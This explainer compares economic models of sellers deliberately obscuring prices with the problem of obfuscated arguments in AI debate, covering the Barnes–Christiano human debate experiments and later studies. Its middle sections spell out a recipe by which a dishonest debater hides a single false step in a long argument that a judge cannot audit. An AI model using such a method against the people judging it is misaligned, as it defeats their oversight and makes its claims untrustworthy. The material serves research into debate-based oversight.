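# Deliberate complexity in markets and obfuscated arguments in AI debate

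## What economists and AI researchers mean by obfuscation

Obfuscation means deliberately making a price, a product or an argument harder to understand or check. Economists mostly use the word for what sellers do, such as a bank spreading its charges over a long schedule of fees or a web shop showing the shipping cost only on the last screen. AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, use it for a problem in AI debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and are rewarded for winning. The two literatures developed separately and measure difficulty differently. Economists usually count the time, effort or money a buyer spends, while debate theorists count the computation an honest debater needs to answer a dishonest one. Both describe a party that knows more than whoever must decide and may gain by making the decision harder.

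### Sellers and buyers

*A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) gives familiar examples of obfuscation in markets, from mattress shops, banks and building contractors. A shop may post the price of a "Sealy Posturepedic Ruby" openly, but a buyer needs time to work out which name another shop uses for the same mattress. To work out the monthly cost of an account, a bank customer has to read through the fees for overdrafts, low balances, cash machines and wire transfers, and then guess how often each will apply. A contractor may talk for an hour before quoting a figure.

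These cases are puzzling because a well-known argument implies that sellers will disclose everything they know. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller with no rivals or repeat customers to deter it from hiding a bad product. Suppose it sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. It may leave the boxes unlabelled or print a vague label, but it may not print a false one. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. A seller who foresees this does best to print the true number.

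In the general version, a product can have any of several qualities, ranked by what a buyer would pay for each if sure of it: p₁ < p₂ < p₃ and so on. A seller of quality *i* can always state that quality exactly and collect p_*i*, so it will choose a vaguer statement only if that brings in at least p_*i*. Buyers will not pay more on average than the goods behind a given statement are worth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, combines these two facts. If every seller receives at least the true worth of its product, and the average payment is no more than the average worth, then no seller receives more than the true worth. In equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, sellers therefore gain nothing by being vague.

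Milgrom calls his version a persuasion game and suggests it as a model of courtroom battles as well as sales. The game also has an awkward second solution, in which the buyer decides to ignore the salesman, so the salesman offers nothing informative. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report that does arrive, which seems fair when the report is precise and true.

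Grossman acknowledges that the argument needs strong assumptions. The seller cannot lie, and the buyer can check every statement afterwards at no cost and thinks hard about why the seller chose those words. Explaining must also be free. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who wants to tell a patient what he has contributed to the study of ulcers, which might take four years' worth of medical school. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can verify that. For goods of this kind, Grossman turns to warranties. A car buyer may be unable to judge the quality of construction but can easily see whether the car breaks down, so a full guarantee against breakdown can replace the explanation.

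Milgrom relaxes a different condition, the buyer's ability to take in every fact. In one variant the salesman has N facts about the product and the buyer can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the weakest one reported. If there are ten test results and the buyer can take in three, the buyer sees the best three and learns only an upper limit on the other seven. A sceptical buyer is still not fooled on average, but can no longer infer all the facts.

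So the disclosure argument depends on checking being easy. *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) shows that even a small difficulty in checking can matter a surprising amount. In its model, there are many identical shops and many buyers. In each period, every shop sets a price and every buyer visits one shop, then either buys there or tries another shop in the next period. In finite time, the price reaches the level that maximises the shops' joint profits, even though no shops collude, rather than falling to cost as one might expect under competition.

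*Firm pricing with consumer search* (Anderson and Renault, 2016) describes the mechanism as a ratchet. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, every shop charges $50, and visiting another shop costs the buyer $1. This $1 is the search cost, meaning the time, effort or money a buyer spends to learn one more offer. A shop that raises its price to $50.90 loses nobody who is already inside, because leaving would cost $1 to save 90 cents. Every shop can reason the same way, so no price below $100 can last. The same argument holds for a search cost of one cent. Without a search cost, competition between just two shops brings the price down to what the item costs them. With a search cost, the price rises to the monopoly level and no buyer searches, because buyers correctly expect the same price everywhere.

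Real markets do not look quite like this, and Diamond did not claim that they do. He wrote that the result "rests heavily on several assumptions", including one he called both important and unrealistic, that each shop keeps a fixed share of customers whatever it charges. If a shop with low prices slowly gains customers, the long-run price falls below the monopoly level, though he doubted that it would fall all the way to cost. The result is also weaker when products differ, because people searching for a mattress they like will come across other prices.

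Informed buyers, who see all prices and fees at no cost, lower prices even for buyers who don't search. Anderson and Renault set out a simple case with two shops that have no costs and 100 buyers who each value the item at $100. Fifty buyers are informed and go to the cheaper shop, while the other fifty see one price each and split evenly between the shops. A shop can always charge $100 and sell only to its 25 uninformed buyers, earning $2,500. It can also cut its price to win the 50 informed buyers, but it will never go below $33.33, because selling to 75 people at that price earns the same $2,500. Each shop therefore varies its price unpredictably between $33.33 and $100. On Anderson and Renault's formula, the uninformed buyers pay about $55 on average and the informed ones about $45. If no buyers were informed, both shops would charge $100, so the uninformed save about $45 each without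 searching.

Diamond's model takes the search cost as given, like the distance between two shops. If such a small cost benefits sellers so much, they have an obvious motive to create one. Ellison and Wolitzky model this by letting each seller choose how long a buyer will need to learn its price.

### Two debaters and a judge

Research on AI debate starts from a problem with human supervision. Developers often train AI systems by having people score their behaviour, but this breaks down when a task is too complicated for the person to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to help with the judging. Both systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one system's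 win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning. Developers would train the systems by self-play, in which a model argues against copies of itself, a method already used to train programs to play Go.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations but has to assess only the last one. Neither debater covers everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or the weather in February. A debate follows one line of argument, and if both players are strong, the fact that this line held up is evidence about all the lines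 they did not pursue.

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hope, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their one small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier about a handwritten digit, only by revealing pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The gain is large, but each revealed pixel was a true fact about the image. Like Grossman's apple seller, the agents could choose what to disclose but could not falsify it. Debaters who argue in ordinary language have far more ways to mislead.

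Irving and colleagues handle long arguments with recursive debate, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until the judge can check one. Their example is counting the prime numbers up to a number so large that no judge could do it directly. Alice states the total and also the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, then her count for at least one of the halves is false, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and so on until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. Twenty halvings reduce a range of about a million numbers to one. The judge only has to add, subtract and run one test, yet Bob can expose any false total if he plays well.

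The same idea gives a general theorem. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE covers problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, even if they take an enormous amount of time. Without debate, the same judge can only check answers that come with a short proof. But the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the lie every time. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to reach that limit.

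The worry about obfuscated arguments is that a dishonest debater can defend a false claim with an argument so long and tangled that neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw, although both may be sure there is one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) write that the dishonest debater can follow a strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest debater to solve a computationally intractable problem to win.

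### Where the comparison comes from

The invitation to apply economics to AI debate came partly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It runs the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025 for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The research agenda includes a page for economists, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. One problem on the page concerns bounded rationality, the limits on what a person or machine can work out before choosing. Most theoretical work on debate represents these as limits on computing power, and the institute asks whether other formal accounts would lead to different equilibria in the debate game. It also asks how a debater with its own aims would choose what to reveal, and under what assumptions debate would then fail. The page lists Milgrom's disclosure paper as a useful starting point. It lists no models of consumer search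 or overlooked fees, although it does suggest taking ideas from behavioural economics.

Economists are among the researchers funded by the institute's Alignment Project. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to the overview page, *The Alignment Project*. The institute's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, features Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who work on the design of rules and information. They plan to study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and what happens when designers choose what the system remembers. Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak also received a grant, for a project on misalignment, robustness and trust, according to the Toulouse School of Economics in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Neither description mentions debate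 or confusing prices.

Research on AI debate has drawn on some economic theory in other ways. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) applies mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to good outcomes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a paper by Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh on mechanism design for alignment.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) is more pessimistic. It proves that in the worst equilibrium of a competitive debate, the judge does no better than by ignoring the debate. The paper compares this to cheap talk, the economists' term for costless messages from a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. The worst equilibrium is close to the solution that Milgrom set aside, in which the buyer stops listening. Milgrom could set it aside because his salesman's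 reports are always true. Whether anyone can do the same for debate depends on how much of what the debaters say the judge can check, and obfuscation makes their claims harder to check.

The closest work on the consumer side is *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which studies AI buyers facing deliberately complex prices in a simulated market with two sellers and does not involve debate. No paper seems to have applied the models of search costs, hidden fees or confusing price formats to AI debate, though the parallel is simple enough that someone may well have drawn it in a blog post or forum thread. The mapping in this reference is therefore its own.

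In that mapping, the seller corresponds to the proposer (the debater who offers an answer), the buyer to the judge, an overlooked fee to a flaw in the argument, and the search cost to the effort of checking one more step. The critic, the debater who attacks the answer, is harder to place. It resembles a rival seller because both try to win the decision from an opponent, but its role is closer to an informed buyer's because it is meant to know things the judge doesn't. The choice matters because in Diamond's market, adding rival sellers leaves the price at the monopoly level, while adding informed buyers lowers it for everyone.

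## The obfuscated argument in debates between people

Irving and others noticed early on that playing a debate optimally might take more computation than any real debater has. This became a practical worry in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI researchers ran debates between people and those defending wrong answers found ways to exploit this limit.

In these debates, people stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the supervisors' problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. If some debating rules reliably led laypeople to reward correct answers, developers might train AI systems under the same rules.

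### The physics debates

Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, with one honestly defending the correct answer while the other had to defend a wrong one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

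Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them and kept returning to their most compelling point. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round covered only one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the debate on the narrow claim left at the end. The team also added rules against evasion and ambiguous wording.

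Crowd workers recruited online made poor judges, partly because they were inattentive. The team began screening them with a short test, accepting only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were careful readers who still found the physics hard. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round.

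In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the new rules had fixed many problems, but that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no fix.

The evidence for this is thin, given its influence. Barnes and Christiano do not say how many debates they ran, how often the dishonest side won, or how accurate the judges were. They thank four people who took part in many debates, plus a few contractors. They support the claim mainly with three worked examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and with their own judgement that these looked like honest arguments. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the examples, the team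 replied "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice. She did not think they had shown this firmly enough to convince others, though she was pessimistic herself.

### How to build an argument nobody can fault

An early case came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. She believed that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which implies that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly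 sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step.

The honest side did have a simple argument, the perpetual motion machine. But a judge who weighed it against the Bernoulli argument would be comparing two whole arguments, which the rounds were supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for making an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim related to their answer that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it. The debater then claims that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either claim, the debater defends it in the same way, with a new sub-claim. After many repetitions, either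 the debater is defending something true, or there are so many false assumptions in play that a false answer follows easily.

The 50% matters because it leaves the opponent with no reason to attack one half of the argument before the other. Barnes and Christiano show this exactly with a small example in logic. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater must defend. Let A, B and C be unrelated statements, each as likely to be true as false, and suppose neither debater knows which they are. The arrow in "X ⇒ Y" means "implies", and the whole statement is false only when X is true and Y is false. The debater defends F with two claims:

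- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both were true, F would be true, so at least one is false. In fact exactly one is. If A is true, then (2) is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, then (1) is false and (2) is true. The honest debater doesn't know A and has to guess which to challenge. If the challenge is to (1), the dishonest debater replies with:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

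If the challenge is to (2), the reply is:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

These four claims are the leaves of the argument, where it stops branching. Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each ends in a true conclusion, so the flaw must be under (2). Since A ⇒ F is now false, (2.1) claims that C implies a false statement. If C is true, (2.1) is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, because it goes from a true premise to a false conclusion. When A is false, the flaw is under (1), and B determines in the same way whether it is in (1.1) or (1.2).

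| A | Other statement that matters | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |

Each row has a probability of one in four. The form of the claims keeps the number of flaws at one, because B ⇒ A is always true when A is true, so everything under a true claim is also true. If the debater had defended A with the simpler pair "B" and "B ⇒ A", a true A would have a false leaf beneath it whenever B was false, and the opponent would have more errors to find.

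The debater can continue like this to any depth. After d rounds of splitting, the full argument has 2ᵈ leaves, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one leaf at random finds the flaw with probability 1/2ᵈ. For ten rounds, that is one chance in 1,024, and even a judge who checked 100 different leaves would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. An honest debater who guesses a branch in each round has the same chance as a judge who checks one leaf. If Bob had to guess at each of the twenty halvings in the prime-counting debate, his chance of finding the flaw would be less than one in a million.

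The dishonest debater's work grows slowly. The debate explores only one branch, so ten rounds take ten new statements. Each extra statement doubles the number of steps in a full check, a far larger increase for the effort than a shop gets by lengthening its price list.

Flaws can also become hard to find without any logical trickery. Barnes and colleagues describe two debaters who can count exactly in short ranges of numbers but have only a rough estimate for long ones. Both know the true total for one long range. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates this total by 8, estimates the count for each half, and adjusts both estimates equally until they add up to the false total. The figure for each half is now 4 too high on average, and the honest debater, who has the same rough estimates, cannot tell where the error lies. After ten halvings, the excess of 8 is spread over 1,024 short ranges,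 so when the debaters reach a range they can count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably right.

Random checking does work when an argument can fail only if many of its steps are wrong. If the conclusion of a 1,024-step argument could be false only when at least a quarter of the steps were wrong, ten random checks would expose a false conclusion about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are robust in this way, or small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw.

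### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano could not find a reliable stylistic sign by which a judge could recognise an obfuscated argument. When a dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion, the honest debater says that it contains a flaw somewhere but cannot say where. When an honest debater makes a long argument for a true conclusion, the dishonest debater says the same. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

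They illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows a number is composite without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. X is chosen so that the factors seem equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the proof of the test contains a mistake without saying where.

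Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, the failure to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that there is none, while the failure to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. Barnes also told Filan that the proof would not be very long. The example shows that an obfuscated argument succeeds only if the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that a real flaw would have turned up by now.

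That was harder to do in the physics debates. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison were also long. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over a single step was between a debater who was about 100% sure and an opponent who said 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Such small doubts add up, so if each of 30 independent steps had a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 29%.

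Grossman's buyer treats an unlabelled box as empty, and a judge could likewise treat every argument that is too long to check as false. This would defeat the obfuscated arguments but also many true ones. In Grossman's market, a seller with a good product can always afford to label it, but experts often have good reasons that they can't explain briefly to a layperson. A physicist with years of practice on similar problems may see at once which approach will work. To justify the answer without that intuition, they have to spell out a much longer argument, whose structure may have little to do with how they reached the answer.

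One reader of the December 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious type. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be of the form "I've done a lot of physics problems, and this approach feels messy", which is the kind of knowledge that debate is bad at checking. An argument that looks suspicious to the expert can still succeed if the expert cannot explain why to the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that an argument looked fishy, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, which is the position of any judge in an unfamiliar field.

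### From PSPACE to MA

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, in language the judge understands, so that each could quote the other's text. An honest debater would find a contradiction or an unsupported sentence in the dishonest argument, and the dishonest debater would have to point to the support or lose. The team accepted that this works and said it was close to how they would expect to run debates in practice. But it only covers arguments short enough to write down in full, and the original appeal of debate was that it might handle far longer ones.

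Complexity theory makes the loss precise. Besides PSPACE, the class limited only by memory, two classes of problem matter here:

- NEXP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked step by step, but the proof may be exponentially long.
- MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, contains the problems where a powerful but untrusted prover can write down a short proof, and a checker with limited time and some random coin tosses can verify it with high probability.

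The OpenAI team had added a rule that lets debaters question earlier copies of each other. This extended the theorem of Irving and colleagues from PSPACE to NEXP, still for debaters with unlimited computing power. The team had hoped that real AI systems would have internal shortcuts for enormous arguments and could unpack just the part the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano later called this hope overly optimistic. If the debaters can do only a reasonable amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

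This is a large retreat, because MA adds little more than coin tosses to what a judge can check without any debate. Debate could still be useful in practice, since an AI system could search for errors in an argument that no person has time to read. But the argument would have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of this size, or by robust arguments. They expected the same limit to affect iterated amplification, a related proposal in which people answer hard questions by using AI systems to answer the sub-questions.

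They saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, which is roughly what Brown-Cohen and colleagues later attempted with prover-estimator debate. The other was to find a way to trust what models learn from data without asking for an argument each time.

### Later studies with human judges

No later study seems to have repeated the physics experiment with enough debates to measure how often obfuscated arguments succeed. Several later studies have tested debate with human judges, but under conditions that make such arguments unlikely.

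The best-known experiment is in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. Debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is good evidence that debate helps when one side is hiding something. But both debaters had the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, so the honest one could in principle find any passage that refuted a false claim.

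The judges made different kinds of mistakes from those in the physics debates. With a single adviser, 52% of errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% came from the honest debater missing an argument or piece of evidence, and Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to miss less. Greater skill should help much less against an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest debater also improves and the honest one still has to search the whole argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses the same design with hidden texts and verified quotations, with both human and AI judges, so it leaves the same gap.

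Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text. Across five experiments with 507 people, AI debaters argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In the main comparison, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser made no significant difference. Even after debate, judges choosing between two statements picked the false one about two times in five. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room for an argument with dozens of steps. The debaters had also not been trained to win debates.

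Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing deliberate complexity with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took AI-written debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, rely on logical fallacies or anchor the judge on early information. In some debates they altered the side accusing the real culprit, and in others the side accusing an innocent suspect. Among 369 judges, the changes together moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

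These numbers may overstate the effect of ordinary padding and jargon, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the changes had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. The experiment also concerns a different weakness. Its judges responded to the style of arguments whose facts both debaters knew, whereas an obfuscated argument can mislead even a judge who ignores style, because the opponent cannot point to a specific flaw.

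Theorists have nevertheless taken the problem seriously. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes it as a major obstacle and credits Barnes's 2020 work. The theoretical case does not depend on the physics debates, since anyone can check the logic example by hand. It is still uncertain how easily a debater can do the same in ordinary language on a question that matters.

A direct test would have dishonest debaters follow the recipe, then ask independent experts to find the flaw, with honest arguments of the same length mixed in. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides some of the material, a set of flawed solutions to problems with notes on what is wrong with them. Researchers can use it to check whether AI debaters identify genuine errors or merely persuade the judge that there is one. They cannot use it to study flaws that nobody can find, because every error in the collection has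 already been found.

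## Models in which sellers make prices slow to learn

In Diamond's market, shops as a group profit when comparing prices takes buyers time or effort. This does not explain why a single shop would waste its own customers' time, since its rivals would share the benefit. Nor would an agreement among shops explain it, because shops that could agree on long waits could just as well agree on high prices. Ellison and Wolitzky show how a shop can profit from delaying its own customers without any such agreement. Their model also offers a way to think about a judge in an AI debate who could find the flaw in an argument but stops looking because the search takes too long.

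### How a delay pays for itself

In the model, several sellers offer the same item. Some buyers are informed and go to the cheapest seller. The rest, called costly searchers, learn a price only by visiting the seller. Each visit takes an unavoidable base time, such as the drive to the shop, plus a delay that the seller chooses, such as a long sales talk. The delay costs the seller nothing. Searchers know the average delay but learn a particular seller's delay only by visiting. After each visit, they can buy from any seller they have visited or go on to another.

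Ellison and Wolitzky's key assumption is that g(t), the disutility of spending a total time t on shopping, is convex, meaning that each extra minute is slightly worse than the one before. This seems realistic, since free time becomes more valuable as less of it remains.

Suppose the cost of spending time t on search is g(t) = t + 0.1t² dollars, where t is in units of five minutes and a visit takes 1 unit if the shop adds no delay. If no shop adds a delay, the first visit costs g(1) = $1.10 and the second costs g(2) − g(1) = $1.30. If the first shop adds a delay of 2 units, the buyer has spent 3 units by the time they learn its price, and visiting a second shop with no delay costs g(4) − g(3) = $5.60 − $3.90 = $1.70. The ten-minute delay makes the second visit 40 cents more expensive, even though the buyer can't recover that time whatever they do next. If g(t) were t, the second visit would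 cost $1 with or without the delay.

In Anderson and Renault's example of two shops and 100 buyers, half of them informed, the average price is about 55% of the top price, however high the top price is. An uninformed buyer who meets the top price can expect to save about 45% of it by visiting the other shop. If that visit costs $1.30, the buyer will stay only when the top price is at most $2.88. So without delays, no shop charges more than $2.88, even though every buyer values the product at $100.

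A shop charging $2.88 never sells to informed buyers, because the other shop is certain to be cheaper. It depends on the costly searchers who came to it first, and they are indifferent between buying and leaving. They would leave if the shop only raised its price, and it would earn nothing extra if it only added a delay. If it adds the delay of 2 and also raises its price to $3.28, they stay, and it earns 40 cents more from each. Ellison and Wolitzky call making both changes at once a double deviation.

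The same move is available at any top price below $100, so no such price can last. Shops cannot gain by going above $100, the monopoly price, because buyers would refuse to pay more even if there were no other shop to visit. A buyer who sees $100 can expect to save $45 at the other shop, so a second visit must cost at least that much to keep the buyer from leaving. Buyers expect the other shop to waste their time too. If both shops take the same time T, the second visit costs g(2T) − g(T) = T + 0.3T², which reaches $45 when T is about 10.7 units, or 54 minutes.

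| | No delays possible | Shops choose the shortest delay that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Top price | $2.88 | $100 |
| Average price for a costly searcher | $1.58 | $55 |
| Length of a visit | 5 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Cost of the visit to the buyer | $1.10 | $22 |
| Each shop's profit | $72 | $2,500 |

Longer delays are also possible, with visits of up to about 84 minutes. If visits took longer than that, costly searchers would expect to lose by shopping at all and would stay at home. In every case, each costly searcher visits only one shop, and the delays work entirely by discouraging further visits.

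g(t) needs to curve only very slightly. If the 0.1 in the example were 0.001, the top price would still be $100, but each visit would have to last more than three hours. Buyers who hardly tire would end up worse off, because the shops need longer delays to keep them from leaving for another shop.

### Cheaper search, more rivals and no rivals

The 54 minutes in the example do not depend on the base time. If a faster website cut the base time from five minutes to one, the shops would add four more minutes of delay, and prices would stay the same. A lower base time therefore leads to more obfuscation, unless search was already so slow that sellers had no need to add any. Ellison and Wolitzky think a full offset is probably too extreme for real markets. They interpret earlier data on online retailers as a sign that obfuscation rises when search gets easier, but not by enough to leave prices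 unchanged. Across their two models, they claim that obfuscation offsets at least part of the fall in base time.

Informed buyers still help everyone, though less than they would without delays. If 80 of the 100 buyers in the example were informed, the average price for a costly searcher would fall from $55 to $27. The costly searcher could then expect to save more from a second visit, so the shops would have to lengthen each visit from 54 to about 70 minutes. The costly searcher's total cost, counting both price and time, would fall from $77 to about $61.

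A monopolist would not obfuscate, because its buyers have no other shop to visit and a delay could only deter some of them from coming. Ellison and Wolitzky therefore describe obfuscation as a consequence of competition. Even a shop that doesn't obfuscate benefits when others do, since its customers expect a long wait everywhere else.

One gap in the model is that if delays are free and buyers always wait for the price, a shop never loses by making the delay longer, however long it already is. Ellison and Wolitzky point out that Bank of America could save money by cutting its telephone staff to one person, but callers would hang up. In an earlier version of the model, they let buyers leave before learning the price, and many of the results still held as long as buyers finished the visits they began.

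Delays may also cost the seller money. A mattress shop has to get the manufacturer to put a different name on the same mattress, and a bank with confusing fees has to answer more complaints. In that case the cheapest sellers add no delay and the most expensive add the most, but in between, delay may not always rise with price. Ellison and Wolitzky work out an example with four sellers in which some with fairly high prices add no delay and let their customers look elsewhere. A regulator therefore could not assume that the more confusing of two sellers was also the more expensive.

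### When buyers do not know what is normal

In Ellison and Wolitzky's other model, the burden of shopping is linear in time rather than convex, so a buyer's tenth hour is no worse than the first. But the buyer does not know how long a price quote normally takes. Someone renovating a kitchen for the first time may spend two hours with a contractor and conclude that every contractor takes two hours.

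In the model, a visit takes the base time, plus the seller's delay, plus an unknown amount θ that is zero on average and the same for all sellers. The buyer observes only the total, so a seller can add delay to make visits to all sellers look slow, which economists call signal jamming. Buyers are not fooled in equilibrium, because they know how much delay to expect at each price and subtract it. But a seller who stopped delaying would still be worse off, because buyers would subtract the usual delay from an unusually short visit and conclude that the other sellers must be quick.

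The sellers choose their delays without knowing θ, so the delays have to deter a second visit even when θ is at its lowest, and they are longer than necessary whenever θ is higher. Ellison and Wolitzky call this the excess obfuscation problem, and it can hurt the sellers too. Suppose that, in the two-shop market, θ could be as low as minus $10 worth of time. To sustain a top price of p, the average visit must take up time worth 0.45p + 10 to the buyer. The average price is 0.55p, so the buyer spends p + 10 in money and time combined, and will stay at home if this exceeds $100. The top price can therefore be at most $90. At that top price, a costly searcher on average pays about $49 for the item, spends about $51 worth of time, and gains nothing from the purchase.

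### Delays that buyers can see

The link between delay and price can also be reversed. In *Ordered Search and Equilibrium Obfuscation* (Wilson 2008), buyers know how hard each seller is to search before they start. Two sellers publicly choose their search costs and then set prices. If both choose zero, every buyer compares prices and competition drives prices down to cost. In equilibrium, one seller chooses zero and the other makes itself hard to search.

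With the same numbers as before, the obfuscating seller must impose a search cost of at least $31. All 50 costly searchers then go to the open seller first and buy there. The open seller can earn $5,000 by charging them $100 each, so it has little reason to cut its price for the informed buyers. The obfuscating seller competes only for those informed buyers and earns $2,500, half as much as its rival. Its average price is about $69, compared with about $85 at the open seller. Wilson suggests that this could explain why Direct Line, a British car insurer, withdrew from price comparison sites and advertised both its withdrawal and its low prices.

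This works only if the seller commits to its search cost before prices are set. If sellers chose price and search cost at the same time, a seller that made itself hard to find would lose customers, because its rival would have no time to respond with a higher price. Wilson therefore thinks the model fits lasting choices, such as where to locate a shop, better than the length of a sales talk. The model also suggests that a judge should not treat difficulty as a sign of dishonesty without asking what the difficulty does for the party that creates it.

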